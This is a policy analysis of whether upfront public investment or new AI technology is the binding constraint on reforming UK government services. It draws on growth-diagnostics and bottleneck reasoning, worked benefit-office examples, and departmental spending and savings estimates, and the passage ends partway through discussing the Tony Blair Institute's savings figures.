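# Is public investment or new technology the binding constraint on AI-driven reform of government services?

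## What it means for money or technology to be the binding constraint

Many governments hope that artificial intelligence (AI) will make public services better and cheaper, often when they have little money to spend. In a typical case, a finance ministry gives a department, say the one that pays disability benefits, the same budget after inflation for each of the next three years. The number of claims is rising, and the ministry tells the department to cover the gap with AI.

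People disagree about whether the department can do it. Some argue that AI needs modern computer systems, usable data and trained staff, which all cost money before they save any, and that a flat budget can't cover them. They see AI as a substitute for funding that ministers would rather not provide. Others answer that a flat budget now buys more because of the technology, so waiting for more money is a mistake. A third group thinks law, organisation and incentives would hold the department back even if it had plenty of money and good software.

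Much of the British state is in roughly this position. The Resolution Foundation's *Spending Review 2025* (2025), a think tank's analysis of the government's multi-year budget, shows real day-to-day spending per person returning to about its 2009-10 level. Every department has to find savings and efficiencies of at least 5% by 2028-29, according to the IFS (Institute for Fiscal Studies, an economic research institute), and the plans include almost £14 billion of efficiency gains in service delivery. AI and digital projects are meant to supply a large part of that sum, according to *An Old Challenge in the New Era* (Hoskins, 2025). The Institute for Government, another think tank, puts annual efficiency savings in day-to-day budgets by 2028-29 at between 0.8% in the education department and 13.1% in HMRC, the tax authority. Demand is also rising. The Institute for Government found that only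 local government, courts and general practice have funding that outpaces expected demand growth by more than 1%, according to Civil Service World's *Spending review 2025*.

Capital spending buys lasting assets, such as a building or a new case-management system. Resource spending covers running costs such as salaries and software subscriptions, so a department that rents an AI tool may be paying for it from the same budget as its staff. Upfront investment is whatever a department spends, from either budget, on systems, data, staff and training before any saving or improvement appears. HM Treasury's *10 Year Efficiency Projections* sets long-term investment beside expected gains for a selection of programmes, so the ministry does not treat the gains as free.

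How much upfront investment AI needs depends a good deal on the software a department already runs. A legacy system is an old computer system that is still in use even though it is out of support, impossible to update, no longer cost-effective or too risky. Hoskins's example is the Police National Computer, which went live in 1974. Technical debt is the future cost an organisation builds up by putting off maintaining and replacing its software. Complementary investment is the spending on data, skills and redesigned work that a technology needs before it produces benefits. For example, a tool that reads medical evidence is not much use while the evidence sits in paper files.

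### Where the idea of a binding constraint comes from

A binding constraint is the one shortage that would improve the result most if relieved, while relieving the others would change little. The idea comes from factory management and development economics, which focus on different things.

The management writer Eliyahu Goldratt set out the theory of constraints in the 1980s. A process made of linked stages runs at the pace of its slowest stage, so money spent on any other stage is mostly wasted. In Goldratt's procedure, a manager first finds the bottleneck, then gets as much as possible out of it as it stands and makes the other stages work to its pace. The manager pays for more capacity there only after taking these steps. Once the bottleneck is gone, the manager starts again, because another stage is now the slowest. Hoskins applies this to a council that issues planning permits. As long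 as the few planners who review complex applications by hand are overloaded, neither a better online form nor faster printing will increase the number of permits issued.

The economists' version is about scarce inputs to a whole economy. Hausmann, Rodrik and Velasco (2005), in *Growth Diagnostics*, were reacting to the long lists of reforms that advisers used to hand to poor countries. A government can carry out only a few reforms at once, and some of those on the list might do nothing, or even harm, while other problems remain. They treat each distortion in the economy as a wedge, τ, between what an activity is worth to society and what it is worth to the people who carry it out. The effect on welfare, u, of a small change in distortion j is

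du/dτⱼ = −λⱼ + Σᵢ λᵢ · ∂(gapᵢ)/∂τⱼ

where gapᵢ is the difference between the social and private value of activity i. The term λⱼ is the direct gain from shrinking distortion j, and it is zero if that distortion does not bind. The sum collects the knock-on effects on every other distorted activity, which can add to the gain or cancel it. Since nobody can work out most of the knock-on effects in advance, Hausmann and colleagues advise going for the reform with the largest λ.

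The binding constraint is not necessarily the largest distortion. Abolishing a heavy tax on foreign borrowing will do little if nobody wants to invest. Similarly, a government's worst computer system may not be what holds its services back.

A comparison of Brazil and El Salvador shows how easy it is to misread a shortage. Both countries had low savings, low investment and short schooling. Brazil was plainly short of savings. Savers there could earn a real overnight interest rate of over 30% in 1998, and the country had borrowed abroad until its debt reached 460% of its exports. El Salvador had some of the lowest interest rates in the region, and its banks had more cash than local borrowers wanted. Investment there was low because there was little worth investing in, and it did not change when money sent home by emigrants rose sharply.

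The same lesson applies to a department with a small technology budget. The budget may be small because the treasury refuses good proposals or because the department has no proposals that would work, so its size alone does not show which is the cause.

### Four tests

*Doing Growth Diagnostics in Practice* (Hausmann, Klinger and Wagner, 2008) turned the approach into working methods. The Millennium Challenge Corporation, the American aid agency that uses these methods most openly, sets out the paper's four tests in its *Constraints Analysis*. The tests are whether the price of the scarce thing is high, whether the result changes when its supply changes, whether people go to expense or risk to get around the shortage, and whether those who need it least do best. None of these tests was designed for government departments, so they need some adapting.

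**Price.** Upfront investment has no market price for departments, so economists use a shadow price, which is an estimate of what it would be worth to a department that lacks it. A reasonable estimate is the return on the best project that the treasury turned down. If departments keep losing bids for systems that would pay for themselves in two years, upfront money is scarce. If technology were scarce, we would expect departments to pay large premiums for the few tools that can do a job, or to pay people to do it by hand because no tool can. A good tool that anybody can rent cheaply is evidence against a shortage of technology. Shadow prices are imprecise, though, and guidance from the INFF (2020), an international programme on development finance, identifies them as a weak point of the whole method.

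**Movement.** Suppose one office gets a large capital grant and a similar office does not. If waiting times fall only in the office with the grant, that suggests that money is the binding constraint. If a much better AI model comes out and offices with unchanged budgets start clearing more cases, that suggests that technology is. MCC warns that some inputs change too slowly for this test to work, but AI changes fast enough that this is hardly a problem. A greater difficulty is that money and technology tend to change together. A pilot, meaning a limited trial before a decision on wider use, often comes with its own funding and extra staff, so it is hard to tell whether the money or the technology changed the result.

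A department's workarounds can suggest which constraint is binding. A department short of capital might rent what it ought to buy, or patch a legacy system for another year. Having staff retype figures from one screen into another is a more ambiguous sign. It might mean the department lacks technology, but in 2026 it more likely lacks the money or permission to connect the two databases, since engineers have known how to do that for decades.

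**Camels and hippos.** The name comes from an illustration by Hausmann, which Hahn quotes in *Dani Rodrik on camels and economic growth*. Camels thrive in the Sahara and hippopotamuses do not, so an observer can infer that the desert lacks water. Similarly, in a state short of upfront money, services that can improve with a browser-based tool and a day's training would do well, while those that first have to replace a large system would lag. In a state short of technology, services that apply fixed rules to tidy data would do well even on old software, while those that depend on judgement about letters and medical reports would lag however much they had to spend.

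Rodrik also used the camel example to warn that asking successful firms about their problems can mislead, because the firms that succeed are those that least need whatever is missing. Hahn doubted this, arguing that a camel in a desert would still worry about water. Both points apply to surveys of civil servants whose AI projects went well. These civil servants may know a lot about the obstacles they met, but the surveys leave out projects that never began.

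Two cautions apply to all of the tests. First, *Diagnosing Human Capital as a Binding Constraint to Growth* (Santos and Hani, 2021) stresses that an input binds only if it is scarcer than the other inputs it works with, so a finding about money alone or technology alone cannot show which one binds. Second, MCC usually finds two or three binding constraints for a country, so identifying only one would be a stronger result than practitioners normally get.

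### A benefit claim in three stages

The two traditions fit together, as an example with invented numbers shows. A benefit claim passes through intake, where clerks register it, then assessment, where an assessor decides it, then payment. Intake can handle 100 claims a day, assessment 60 and payment 90. Assume enough people apply to keep intake busy at any speed considered here. The office therefore pays 60 claims a day, and the backlog awaiting assessment grows by 40 a day.

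Now the department buys an AI system that raises intake capacity to 150 claims a day. The office still pays 60 a day, so the pile grows by 90 a day instead of 40. Applicants get a quicker acknowledgement but then wait longer for a decision.

Assessment is different because either more staff or new technology would speed it up. Suppose 20 assessors each decide three claims a day, or 60 in total. Hiring ten more would raise the total to 90. So would an AI tool that summarises the evidence and cuts the time each claim takes by a third, because each assessor could then decide four and a half claims a day. Either change would raise the number of claims the office pays from 60 to 90 a day. Doing both would add nothing further, because the payment stage can handle only 90.

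| Change | Intake | Assessment | Payment | Claims paid per day | Slowest stage |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 100 | 60 | 90 | 60 | Assessment |
| AI at intake | 150 | 60 | 90 | 60 | Assessment |
| Ten more assessors, or AI at assessment | 100 | 90 | 90 | 90 | Assessment and payment |
| Ten more assessors and AI at assessment | 100 | 135 | 90 | 90 | Payment |
| The same, with faster payment | 100 | 135 | 120 | 100 | Intake |
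| The same, with AI at intake as well | 150 | 135 | 120 | 120 | Payment |

The intake system that was useless at the start adds 20 claims a day in the last row. So when a trial of an AI tool disappoints, the reason may be where the department put the tool more than the tool itself. Two consultants, Bolton and Ainsley (2026), similarly claim in *Government may need to rethink its search area* that the efficiencies behind Britain's 2025 spending targets will probably come from AI in back-office work, not from chatbots for the public.

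The stages are not quite as separate as they appear in the table. An intake tool that chases missing documents would save assessors time, so it would really be an investment in assessment. Saving time at one stage can also add work at another. Hoskins imagines a police force that uses AI to write up witness statements, which saves officers time but takes up prosecutors' and courts' time if the statements are less accurate.

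The example so far shows where the bottleneck is, but we need prices to tell whether money or technology is the binding constraint. Suppose ten extra assessors cost £450,000 a year, at £45,000 each, and the AI tool costs £600,000 to connect to the department's legacy system and £150,000 a year to run. The tool is £300,000 a year cheaper to run than the extra staff, so it pays back its connection cost in two years. If the department cannot raise the £600,000, upfront money is the binding constraint, even though the technology exists and would save money. If the tool makes too many mistakes to use, technology is the constraint, and money can only buy more people. If the rules require an assessor to read every page whatever the summary contains, the tool saves little, and changing the rules is worth more than the £600,000.

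Goldratt also advised getting the most out of a bottleneck before paying to widen it. If assessors spend a fifth of the day on phone calls that intake clerks could take, moving the calls to the clerks would raise assessment from 60 claims a day to 75. The change needs only a manager with the authority to make it, with no new software and hardly any money.

### Complements and substitutes

Behind the whole dispute there are two pictures of how inputs combine. Write F for funding, T for technology and O for organisation, each measured by the amount of service it could support. If they are complements, each useless without the others, then

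output = min(F, T, O)

and if they are substitutes,

output = aF + bT + cO

where a, b and c are fixed weights. Put F at 60, T at 90 and O at 80. With complements, output is 60, and raising T to 150 leaves it at 60. With substitutes and equal weights of one third, output is about 77, and the same rise in technology lifts it to about 97. In the second model a treasury can take 30 units of funding away, add 30 units of technology, and lose nothing.

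The claim that AI can replace funding assumes the second model, or something close to it. That makes the claim hard to reconcile with the idea of a binding constraint, because in a weighted sum more of any input always helps, and the only question is which input is cheapest.

Real services involve both substitutes and complements. Within the assessment stage, the AI tool and the ten extra assessors were perfect substitutes, but assessment and payment were complements. A vendor may therefore be right that a tool does the work of ten people on one task, but wrong about how much it would improve the whole service.

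There is a better model for those who put their hopes in the technology, and it does not need the weighted sum. Let technology multiply what each unit of funding buys:

output = min(A × F, O)

With A at 1 and F at 60, output is 60. If new AI raises A to 1.5, the same funding could support 90, but output rises only to 80, where organisation becomes the limit. A flat budget could meet rising demand this way, but somebody has to pay for the rise in A. If the new system costs 15 units in its first year and brings no benefit until the second, output falls to 45 before it climbs to 80. On a flat budget, the upfront investment comes out of the service itself, and a department with a long queue may be unable to absorb that dip. A grant or loan of 15 units would prevent it. Most of the disagreement between those who put investment first and those who put technology first is about how large the dip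 is and whether newer AI tools have made it small enough to ignore, which are factual questions.

### Saved time and saved money

A time saving is staff time freed by a tool, whether or not the budget falls or output rises. A cashable saving lowers actual spending, which frees money for other uses. Suppose AI at intake frees half the working day of 20 clerks in the benefits office, which is the time of ten people. If all 20 stay in their jobs and the day fills up with other things, the department has a time saving but no cashable saving. If it leaves ten posts empty as people retire, it has a cashable saving equal to their pay, less the cost of the tool. If it trains ten clerks as assessors, spending stays the same and the office pays 90 claims a day instead of 60. This raises public-sector productivity, the amount of service produced for each unit of staff, equipment and other inputs, but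 there is still no cashable saving.

HM Treasury's *Departmental Efficiency Plans* (2025) defines a technical efficiency as either the same output for less input or more output for the same input, and distinguishes this from simply stopping an activity. HM Treasury's *2025-26 departmental efficiency and savings performance* (2026) reports £9.2 billion of efficiencies across government in that year. It separately lists another £7.2 billion of "savings", which cover falls in demand, policy changes and decisions not to go ahead with planned spending. The Department for Work and Pensions, which pays most British benefits, reported £417 million of efficiencies and £31 million of savings. Because an efficiency can be extra output at the same cost, these totals do not show how much cash AI, or anything else, has released.

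The difference between saving staff time and saving money matters most when a ministry cuts the budget before the savings arrive. Both the UK government's claim of £45 billion in possible savings and the Tony Blair Institute's estimates of what AI could do for government depend in part on how much freed time turns into cash. Freeing half a day for each of ten clerks does not by itself reduce the department's bills, which it must now pay from a smaller budget.

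## The case that investment has to come first

AI appeals to ministers with flat budgets and rising demand partly because it seems to spare them from either finding more money or letting services get worse, both of which voters dislike. The Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research institute, published the commentary *AI in the public sector* in 2024, two weeks after Labour took office. It describes a "doom loop" of underfunding and struggling services. The new government had little room for large spending increases and hoped that AI would break the loop. The institute thought the idea worth exploring but was far from sure it would work.

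People who want investment first mostly agree that AI tools can be useful. But they argue that a department that has put off paying for data, systems and training for fifteen years still has to pay for them, even if it buys an AI tool. It can't use the savings from AI to do so, because those savings don't begin until somebody has paid.

### What is missing, and who says so

Those who hold this view disagree about what governments failed to pay for, and so about how much it would cost to put right.

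The Ada Lovelace Institute argued that government mainly lacked knowledge. An official survey had found 37% of public bodies using AI and about as many piloting or planning it, but nobody in government knew which tools were in use across the public sector, let alone which ones worked. The institute found little evidence of cost savings in practice and warned ministers against treating AI as a "quick win". It wanted public records of AI tools, proper evaluation, stricter conditions for suppliers and more skills inside government. These measures cost little compared with replacing a large computer system, so a government could accept this version of the argument without finding much new money.

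Critch and Luke, researchers at the Productivity Institute in Manchester, are more suspicious of the government's motives. In *What do we Know About Labour's AI Policy, and will it Work?*, they accuse it of "techno-solutionism", meaning that it treats political problems as if they had computable answers. They say ministers relied heavily on AI savings in the 2025 Spending Review while most public-sector data remained locked in outdated systems.

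In *From legacy to leadership*, written for the think tank Re:State, Ganesharatnam and Hill (2026) argue that governments of all parties failed to invest in software and left public services with a "deadweight" of legacy systems. Horton (2026), in *Public sector reform 'will stall' without legacy IT overhaul*, reports their warning that fragmented data and ageing software could undermine the government's AI plans, and that isolated pilots will not make up for these problems. In 2024 the think tank, then called Reform, asked for a £1 billion AI Transformation Fund that would pay only for projects already supported by evidence, according to Think Digital Partners' *Think tank calls for government rewire on AI* (2024).

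The largest figures come from the health service. Soon after the election, the health secretary asked Ara Darzi, a surgeon and independent member of the House of Lords, to examine the NHS. In *Independent Investigation of the National Health Service in England* (2024), Darzi blamed politicians for much of the NHS's condition. He found that capital investment in the 2010s fell £37 billion short of what peer countries spent (Bloomberg, *England's NHS broken by £37 billion investment gap, report finds*, 2024). That would have been enough to rebuild or refurbish every GP practice in the country, according to Civil Service World's *Darzi review*. The health department also moved £4.3 billion from NHS capital budgets to day-to-day spending between 2014-15 and 2018-19. Much of the missing investment was in buildings and equipment, so only some of it bears on AI, but a hospital with failing wards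 is unlikely to put new software first.

Darzi looked at what the NHS had not spent in the past, but the government had published no figure for what digitisation would cost from here, so the Health Foundation, an independent charity, hired PA Consulting to estimate it. *Cost of digitising NHS social care* puts the capital needed at about £8 billion across the UK. Tech Monitor, a trade publication, reports that the rest of the estimate is £3 billion in one-off running costs and £2 billion a year after that. Over five years this comes to 8 + 3 + (5 × 2) = £21 billion, including £14.75 billion for England.

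LBC notes that the estimate covers training and the move to new systems as well as hardware and patient records. The Health Foundation's Malte Gerhold told Healthcare Management that the government must "fund the change not just the tech". The National Audit Office's *Digital transformation in the NHS* (2020) put the cost of an earlier strategy at £8.1 billion, most of it for the five years to 2023-24. The two figures differ in scope, since the newer one includes social care and covers the whole of the UK. Both are costs, and a treasury would also want to know what benefits the money would bring.

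### Why the bill comes before the benefit

In *The Productivity J-Curve* (2021), the economists Erik Brynjolfsson, Daniel Rock and Chad Syverson modelled the delay for general-purpose technologies such as electricity, computers and AI. Many industries can use these technologies, but only after complementary investment. Most of that investment is intangible, such as redesigning jobs and retraining staff, so statisticians largely fail to count it as investment.

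The J-curve follows from that gap in the accounts. Early on, a firm moves workers from making its product to preparing for the technology. Statisticians count those workers as an input but don't count what they build as an output, so measured productivity falls. Later, when the firm uses what it has built, output rises with no recorded investment to explain it, and measured productivity grows faster than true productivity. On a graph, the line dips and then climbs like a J. The economists estimated that American productivity at the end of 2017 would have been 15.9% higher than the official level if statisticians had counted the hidden investment that went with computer hardware and software.

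In the benefits office example, 20 assessors decide 60 claims a day, and the AI tool would raise that to 90. Suppose that before the tool works, staff have to spend five person-years sorting out records, testing the tool and writing new procedures. If the office takes five assessors off claims for a year to do this, output falls to 45 claims a day, and measured productivity falls from 3 claims per assessor to 45 / 20 = 2.25. Productivity appears to fall because the office's figures leave out the preparation. If we value that work at the 15 claims a day those five people would otherwise have decided, productivity is (45 + 15) / 20 = 3, the same as before.

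An office with a long queue may decide it can spare only one assessor, and the preparation then takes five years. The table compares the possibilities over five years of 250 working days each. It leaves out the price of the tool, which is the same in every case where the office uses it.

| Plan | Claims per day, year 1 | Claims per day, years 2 to 5 | Claims decided in five years |
|---|---|---|---|
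| No AI | 60 | 60 | 75,000 |
| Five assessors prepare for one year | 45 | 90 | 101,250 |
| One assessor prepares for five years | 57 | 57 | 71,250 |
| Five prepare for one year, with temporary replacements | 60 | 90 | 105,000 |

The slow plan does worse over five years than having no AI, because its benefits start only in the sixth year. Anyone who judged the tool after five years would conclude that it had failed.

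The five temporary replacements would cost £45,000 each, or £225,000 in total. Compared with the slow plan, that money buys 33,750 extra decisions at less than £7 each, when the office normally pays £60 in assessors' wages for a decision. Compared with the fast plan, it buys only 3,750 extra decisions at the usual £60 each. Upfront money is therefore worth much more to an office that would otherwise change slowly over years than to one that can tolerate a bad year. Advocates of investment think most public services are in the first group.

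Using the J-curve this way has three weaknesses. In national statistics the dip is partly an artefact of measurement, but the people whose claims wait an extra few months face a real delay. More seriously, the economists were describing technologies that eventually succeeded. A project that is going to fail also begins with high costs and falling output, so a manager can always say it is at the bottom of its J-curve. The calculation also depends on the five person-years of preparation, and a tool that could sort out the records itself would shrink the dip.

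### What the British state spends

The fullest figures on spending are in the *State of digital government review* (2025) from the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT), then the ministry in charge of digital government. The review draws on a survey of more than 500 technical and non-technical leaders in 120 public organisations, 17 further datasets covering over 100 organisations, and conversations with more than 65 people and bodies inside and outside government. Many of those surveyed would gain from larger technology budgets, so their opinions about funding deserve somewhat less weight. The accounting figures are less open to that objection.

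DSIT found that the public sector spent about £26 billion on digital technology and data in 2023. Central government spent £11 billion, the NHS £8 billion and local government £5 billion. The total was 5.9% of day-to-day public spending, compared with an average of 8% for comparable organisations. DSIT describes this as around 30% below the benchmark, although 5.9% is closer to a quarter below 8%. To reach 8%, the public sector would have to spend about £35 billion a year, £9 billion more than it did in 2023.

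On average, leaders in central government classed about 28% of their systems as legacy. Estimates ranged from 10% to 60% across organisations and reached about 70% in some police forces. Around 15% of respondents could not give an estimate. The trend is also unclear. The review's summary reports that legacy rose from 26% of central government systems in 2023 to 28% in 2024, but the main text reports that legacy systems increased by 26%, a much faster rise. The Government Digital Service's *Understanding our digital systems* sets autumn 2026 as the date for gathering fuller data.

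The government gives a red rating to legacy systems that are both likely to cause problems and likely to do serious damage when they do. DSIT found that 28% of red-rated systems had no funding for repair or replacement. About 22% of legacy systems were red-rated, so unfunded red-rated systems made up around 6% of all legacy systems.

Half of the respondents said that money budgeted for fixing legacy systems was frequently spent on something else. The Driver and Vehicle Licensing Agency (DVLA), for example, delayed work on a red-rated vehicle system because it needed the money for an urgent change in the law. A senior NHS leader told the reviewers that priorities were reset at least once a year, and that what ministers wanted always came before work to "fix the stack". Delay makes the remaining work harder and more expensive.

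Upkeep takes a large share of what is left. Some public bodies, including the Department for Work and Pensions and NHS England, spend as much as 70–85% of their technology budgets on keeping existing systems running. Heavily regulated private industries spend 67–70%, and the firms that best control these costs spend closer to 60%. A public body at the bottom of the range is therefore no worse off than a typical bank or insurer, but one at the top has only 15p in the pound for anything new, compared with about 40p at the best firms.

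The Open Contracting Partnership's *How to get public servants to work outside of their silos* surveyed 115 British public servants and found that funding was the biggest obstacle to dealing with legacy systems. The Audit Office of South Australia's *Review of legacy ICT systems* (2026) found that state agencies often kept old systems because they lacked the funding, the staff or a workable replacement. The auditors also found few formal risk assessments and incomplete lists of systems. An agency that doesn't know which systems it has will struggle to write a good bid for funding.

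The Treasury's findings are perhaps the most telling, because critics usually blame it for the shortage and it had no obvious reason to exaggerate the problem. HM Treasury's *Performance Review of Digital Spend* (2025) reports that there is often too little funding to maintain and improve digital services. Departments treat running costs as something they can cut during the year, and since 2021 some have cut approved projects to cover other pressures. The evidence base is small, with 18 survey responses, 35 workshop participants and 21 interviews.

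### Money of the wrong kind

A department can have money for technology and still be unable to buy what it needs. Twenty years ago it would have bought servers and software licences outright with capital, but suppliers now mostly sell subscriptions, which are resource spending. Government funding has not adjusted to this change. DSIT found that only 43–46% of the new digital spending that officials examined in the 2020 and 2021 spending reviews was resource spending, compared with a benchmark of 78% for public bodies. Only one in five survey respondents thought the funding model allowed them to invest in digital services and run them effectively.

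Departments respond by buying whatever fits the budget they have. They can often charge a contractor's fees to a capital project, which they can't easily do with a permanent employee's salary. A contractor costs £182,000 a year on average, compared with £61,000 for a permanent specialist. HM Treasury also found that when projects approved as capital spending turned out to depend on subscriptions, departments had difficulty moving the money into their day-to-day budgets.

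The Health Foundation puts the cost of introducing new systems in the NHS at £21 billion, of which only £8 billion is capital. If ministers provided only the capital, hospitals would have the new systems without the £13 billion needed for training, transition and running costs.

Letting departments switch freely between the two budgets would help a council pay for cloud software, but it would also help a hospital in deficit spend its equipment budget on wages. The health department's £4.3 billion transfer, cited in the Darzi review, was a switch between these budgets and is a reason for caution. In Estonia, according to HM Treasury, officials instead have to plan for running costs when they approve a project's capital, and they estimate maintenance at 20% of the capital cost over a system's five-year life.

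### Crisis funding and Re:State's remedy

Re:State attributes the shortage to politics. In *Re:State calls for taskforce to modernise government IT* (Lagonsin, 2026), Joe Hill, a former Treasury official who co-wrote the report, says that "in Westminster the money doesn't get prioritised for tech". When budgets are tight, managers put off replacing a hospital's servers because their age, unlike the hospital's waiting list, isn't visible. As systems get older, other systems come to depend on them, which makes them harder to replace. They get attention when something breaks. Re:State's examples include Guy's and St Thomas', a London hospital trust whose data centres failed in a heatwave. Re:State argues that government should pay for replacements before a failure forces it to.

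To get that money spent, Ganesharatnam and Hill want the Government Digital Service to share the cost of upgrades with the public bodies that own the systems. Re:State compares this match funding to venture capital. In the benefits office, connecting the AI tool cost £600,000 and paid for itself in two years. If the centre paid half, the office would recover its share in one year. Matching also filters the bids to some extent, because a body that must spend its own money has a reason to leave out projects it doesn't believe in.

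Matched funding would work less well in the places that are shortest of money. A council that can't raise £600,000 may not be able to raise £300,000 either, and DSIT found that shortfalls against the benchmark were greatest in local government. Matching also does little for repairs that only prevent failures, because the public body still pays half and gets no cashable saving. The US government's Technology Modernization Fund has a similar limitation, since agencies repay it out of their savings.

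Re:State's other proposals try to address this second problem by making neglect more uncomfortable. Senior officials would have to report each year on the risks from obsolete systems, and departments would have to assess the technology that a new policy depends on. Government Transformation's *Government must act on "ticking time bomb" of outdated software* reports that Re:State also wants faster trials of "funding services, not projects", so that a team keeps its budget after launch. Much of this is about incentives and rules, and Re:State has since focused on them more. Its *The Scaling State* (2026), published in October, accepts that government has invested in digital services and asks why so little of that work has spread.

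### Would more money be well spent?

The benchmark can't settle whether investment is the binding constraint, because it is an average of what other organisations spend and nobody has shown that the average is the right amount. El Salvador also invested little, and extra savings would not have helped it. The size of the gap also depends on the method used, since it is around 30% as a share of day-to-day spending, but DSIT puts it at 78% per employee. DSIT cautions that funding is not the only factor in performance and lists it as one of five root causes, alongside leadership, structure, measurement and talent.

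Some of the existing £26 billion could also be better spent. About 55% of it pays for contractors, consultants and managed services, and less than a third of leaders think the balance between in-house staff and outside help is cost-effective. Replacing all of the roughly 17,500 contractors with permanent employees at current pay would save about £2.1 billion a year, nearly a quarter of the gap with the benchmark. The actual saving would be smaller. About half of the civil service's digital recruitment campaigns failed in 2024, largely because pay was too low, and raising salaries would take more of the resource funding that departments lack.

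Better evidence would show whether results change when funding changes, but the review's figures are hard to use. The text says that digital spending rose by 11% over five years, while a footnote describes the 11% as an annual growth rate for 2019 to 2023, before adjusting for inflation. If the total rise was 11%, spending fell in real terms, because prices rose by about a fifth, and that would help explain why legacy systems piled up. If spending grew by 11% a year, it rose by about half without reducing the share of legacy systems, which would count against the case for more money. *Rewiring the state* (2026), a report by MPs on the Science, Innovation and Technology Committee, says the data on digital spending are too poor for the government to make informed decisions.

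Cloud computing comes closest to a test. Central government set aside £1.3 billion for moving systems from its own machines to rented ones, and by 2024 around 55% of central organisations had more than 60% of their systems in the cloud. Councils, police forces and the NHS were further behind. This suggests that protected money gets results, though central government also had a cloud-first policy and more specialist staff than councils. But most organisations copied their old systems across with little redesign, so in most cases the service worked the same way as before.

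For AI, nobody knows how many good projects go unfunded. The Treasury expects a case that sets costs against benefits, but DSIT found that only 16% of AI projects had forecast costs and only 8% showed measurable benefits. An official who rejects a bid without those figures can't tell from the paperwork whether the project would have paid for itself in two years or wasted public money. The Treasury has proposed funding experimental technology in stages, with a small sum first and more if the project makes progress. The Institute for Government welcomed the government's plan for this kind of flexible funding model. Staged funding would pay for some of the upfront work that advocates of investment want and, over time, produce the evidence on returns that their case lacks.

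## The case that new technology changes what government can do

People who want investment first expect long and costly preparation before AI is of much use. Those who put technology first think recent AI has made that preparation much shorter, so a department with a flat budget can start now.

Until a few years ago, software could take over a task only if a programmer could write it down as rules. A computer could work out a pension from a date of birth and a record of contributions, but it could not find the two sentences in a doctor's letter about how far the patient can walk, so benefits departments paid people to do that. Language models can read the letter, transcribe the phone call that follows it and draft a decision for an assessor to correct. Departments can rent these models by the month, and the price of a given level of ability keeps falling.

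The Tony Blair Institute and Faculty's *Governing in the Age of AI* (2024) makes this argument most fully. Faculty is a British company that builds AI systems, so it stands to gain if ministers agree. The two organisations describe the same "doom loop" that worried the Ada Lovelace Institute, and add that low pay drives good staff away. They think AI offers a way out because it is now general-purpose, whereas earlier AI systems were each built for one job. In the first section's model, AI raises A, the amount of service each pound of funding can support.

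Their boldest example is the Personal Independence Payment, a British disability benefit. They claim that better triage with AI could clear the backlog of new claims in ten months or less, for under £100,000 in extra processing costs. With around 444,000 new claims a year, that is about 27p per new claim over those ten months, which is small enough to fund without a capital grant. But the figure covers only processing, so connecting the tool to the department's systems would presumably cost extra. Triage also mainly changes the order in which assessors see claims, so the backlog would shrink only if the tool took some work off the assessors as well.

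The way AI has spread fits the argument better. For *Is generative AI really changing public sector work?*, Esnaashari, Sippy and colleagues (2026) surveyed 3,362 public-sector workers in ten countries in March 2025. In Britain, 55% had used generative AI at work, up from 22% in the team's 2023 survey, but only 36% said their organisation had adopted AI. In the EU countries, 65% had used it and 19% said their organisation had adopted AI. Staff had mostly started using the tools on their own, without a programme or a business case. The team recruited respondents through Prolific, a website that pays people to answer surveys, so the true figures are probably lower. The most common use was writing emails, and the least common was working directly with the public. Staff can evidently start using a general-purpose tool without much upfront investment, but that doesn't mean they use it at the stage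 that delays the service.

### Counting what could be automated

Researchers at the Alan Turing Institute, Britain's national institute for data science and AI, tried to measure how much government work AI could take on. *AI for bureaucratic productivity* (Straub, Hashem and colleagues, 2024) lists 377 services run by 57 central government organisations and estimates that they handle about 965 million transactions a year. More than 600 million of these come from a single service that tells people whether a vehicle is taxed, without involving an official. The researchers concentrated on 201 services in which somebody has to make a decision, which account for 143 million transactions.

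For each service, a researcher worked through the online application and chose the tasks an official would have to do to process it from a standard list of 193, such as checking that information is accurate. The researchers classed each task as routine, meaning repetitive and governed by rules, or non-routine. A service's score is in effect the share of its tasks that are routine. A licence application with eight tasks, six of them routine, would score 0.75, which is the threshold for "highly automatable".

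About 120 million of the 143 million transactions (84%) reached the threshold. Saving one minute on each would free 2 million hours a year, the working time of about 1,200 people, or around 0.24% of the roughly 500,000 civil servants at the time. Even saving ten minutes on each would free only 2.4%. The total possible saving is larger, because the count leaves out councils, the NHS and all the work of managing existing claims.

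The 84% figure supports the case for new technology less than it seems to, because software has been able to automate routine, rule-based tasks for decades. Straub and colleagues had no measure of how many of these tasks were already automated before their study began. If officials still do much of this work by hand, the reason can't be a shortage of technology and is more likely to be money or organisation.

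The case for language models in particular has to rest on the other 16%, or about 23 million transactions. The researchers looked closely at 20 services with little routine work, including applications for benefits and visas, and judged that generative AI had medium potential in 14 and high potential in one. They made these judgements through desk research, without involving the officials who run the services.

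One of their side findings does favour general-purpose tools. Government services are introduced and withdrawn so quickly that the researchers found recorded transaction volumes for only 118 of the 377. A system built for one service may take years to finish and then outlast that service, whereas a department can move a general-purpose model to the replacement service.

### The Tony Blair Institute's £37 billion

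The most influential estimate of what AI could save is in the Tony Blair Institute's *The Potential Impact of AI on the Public-Sector Workforce* (2024), published five days after Labour won the general election. It starts from the public-sector pay bill, which was £240 billion in 2022–23 for nearly 6 million employees.

The institute estimates that AI could partly automate more than 40% of the tasks these people do. Partly automating a task saves only some of the time it takes, so the overall saving is about a fifth of working time. A fifth of £240 billion is £48 billion.

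Some of that time would not save money. About 2.3 million people work in professions with severe shortages, such as nurses, doctors, care workers and science teachers, and many do unpaid overtime. The institute assumes that AI would let them go home earlier and do their jobs better, with no job cuts. Excluding them reduces the saving from a fifth of working time to a sixth, worth £41 billion a year. They are well over a third of the workforce but account for only about £7 billion of the original saving, so nearly all the money comes from other staff, especially administrative staff.

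The costs cover technology, better data systems, training and redundancy payments. They average £4 billion a year in the first five-year parliament and £7 billion a year in the second, then settle at about £4 billion a year. The long-run net saving is £37 billion a year (£41 billion minus £4 billion).

| Period | Cost | What the institute expects in return |
|---|---|---|
| First five years | £4 billion a year, £20 billion in all | £15 billion more than the cost, a ratio of 1.8 to 1 |
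| Next five years | £7 billion a year, £35 billion in all | Rollout largely complete by the end |
| Long run | About £4 billion a year | £41 billion a year gross, £37 billion net |
| Whole programme | | A ratio of 9 to 1 |

The £37 billion is a cashable saving only if the government cuts the workforce by about a sixth, or around a million people. The institute put the job losses at about 1.15 million over two decades (Dunton, 2024, *Blair pushes potential for AI to reduce public sector workforce costs*).

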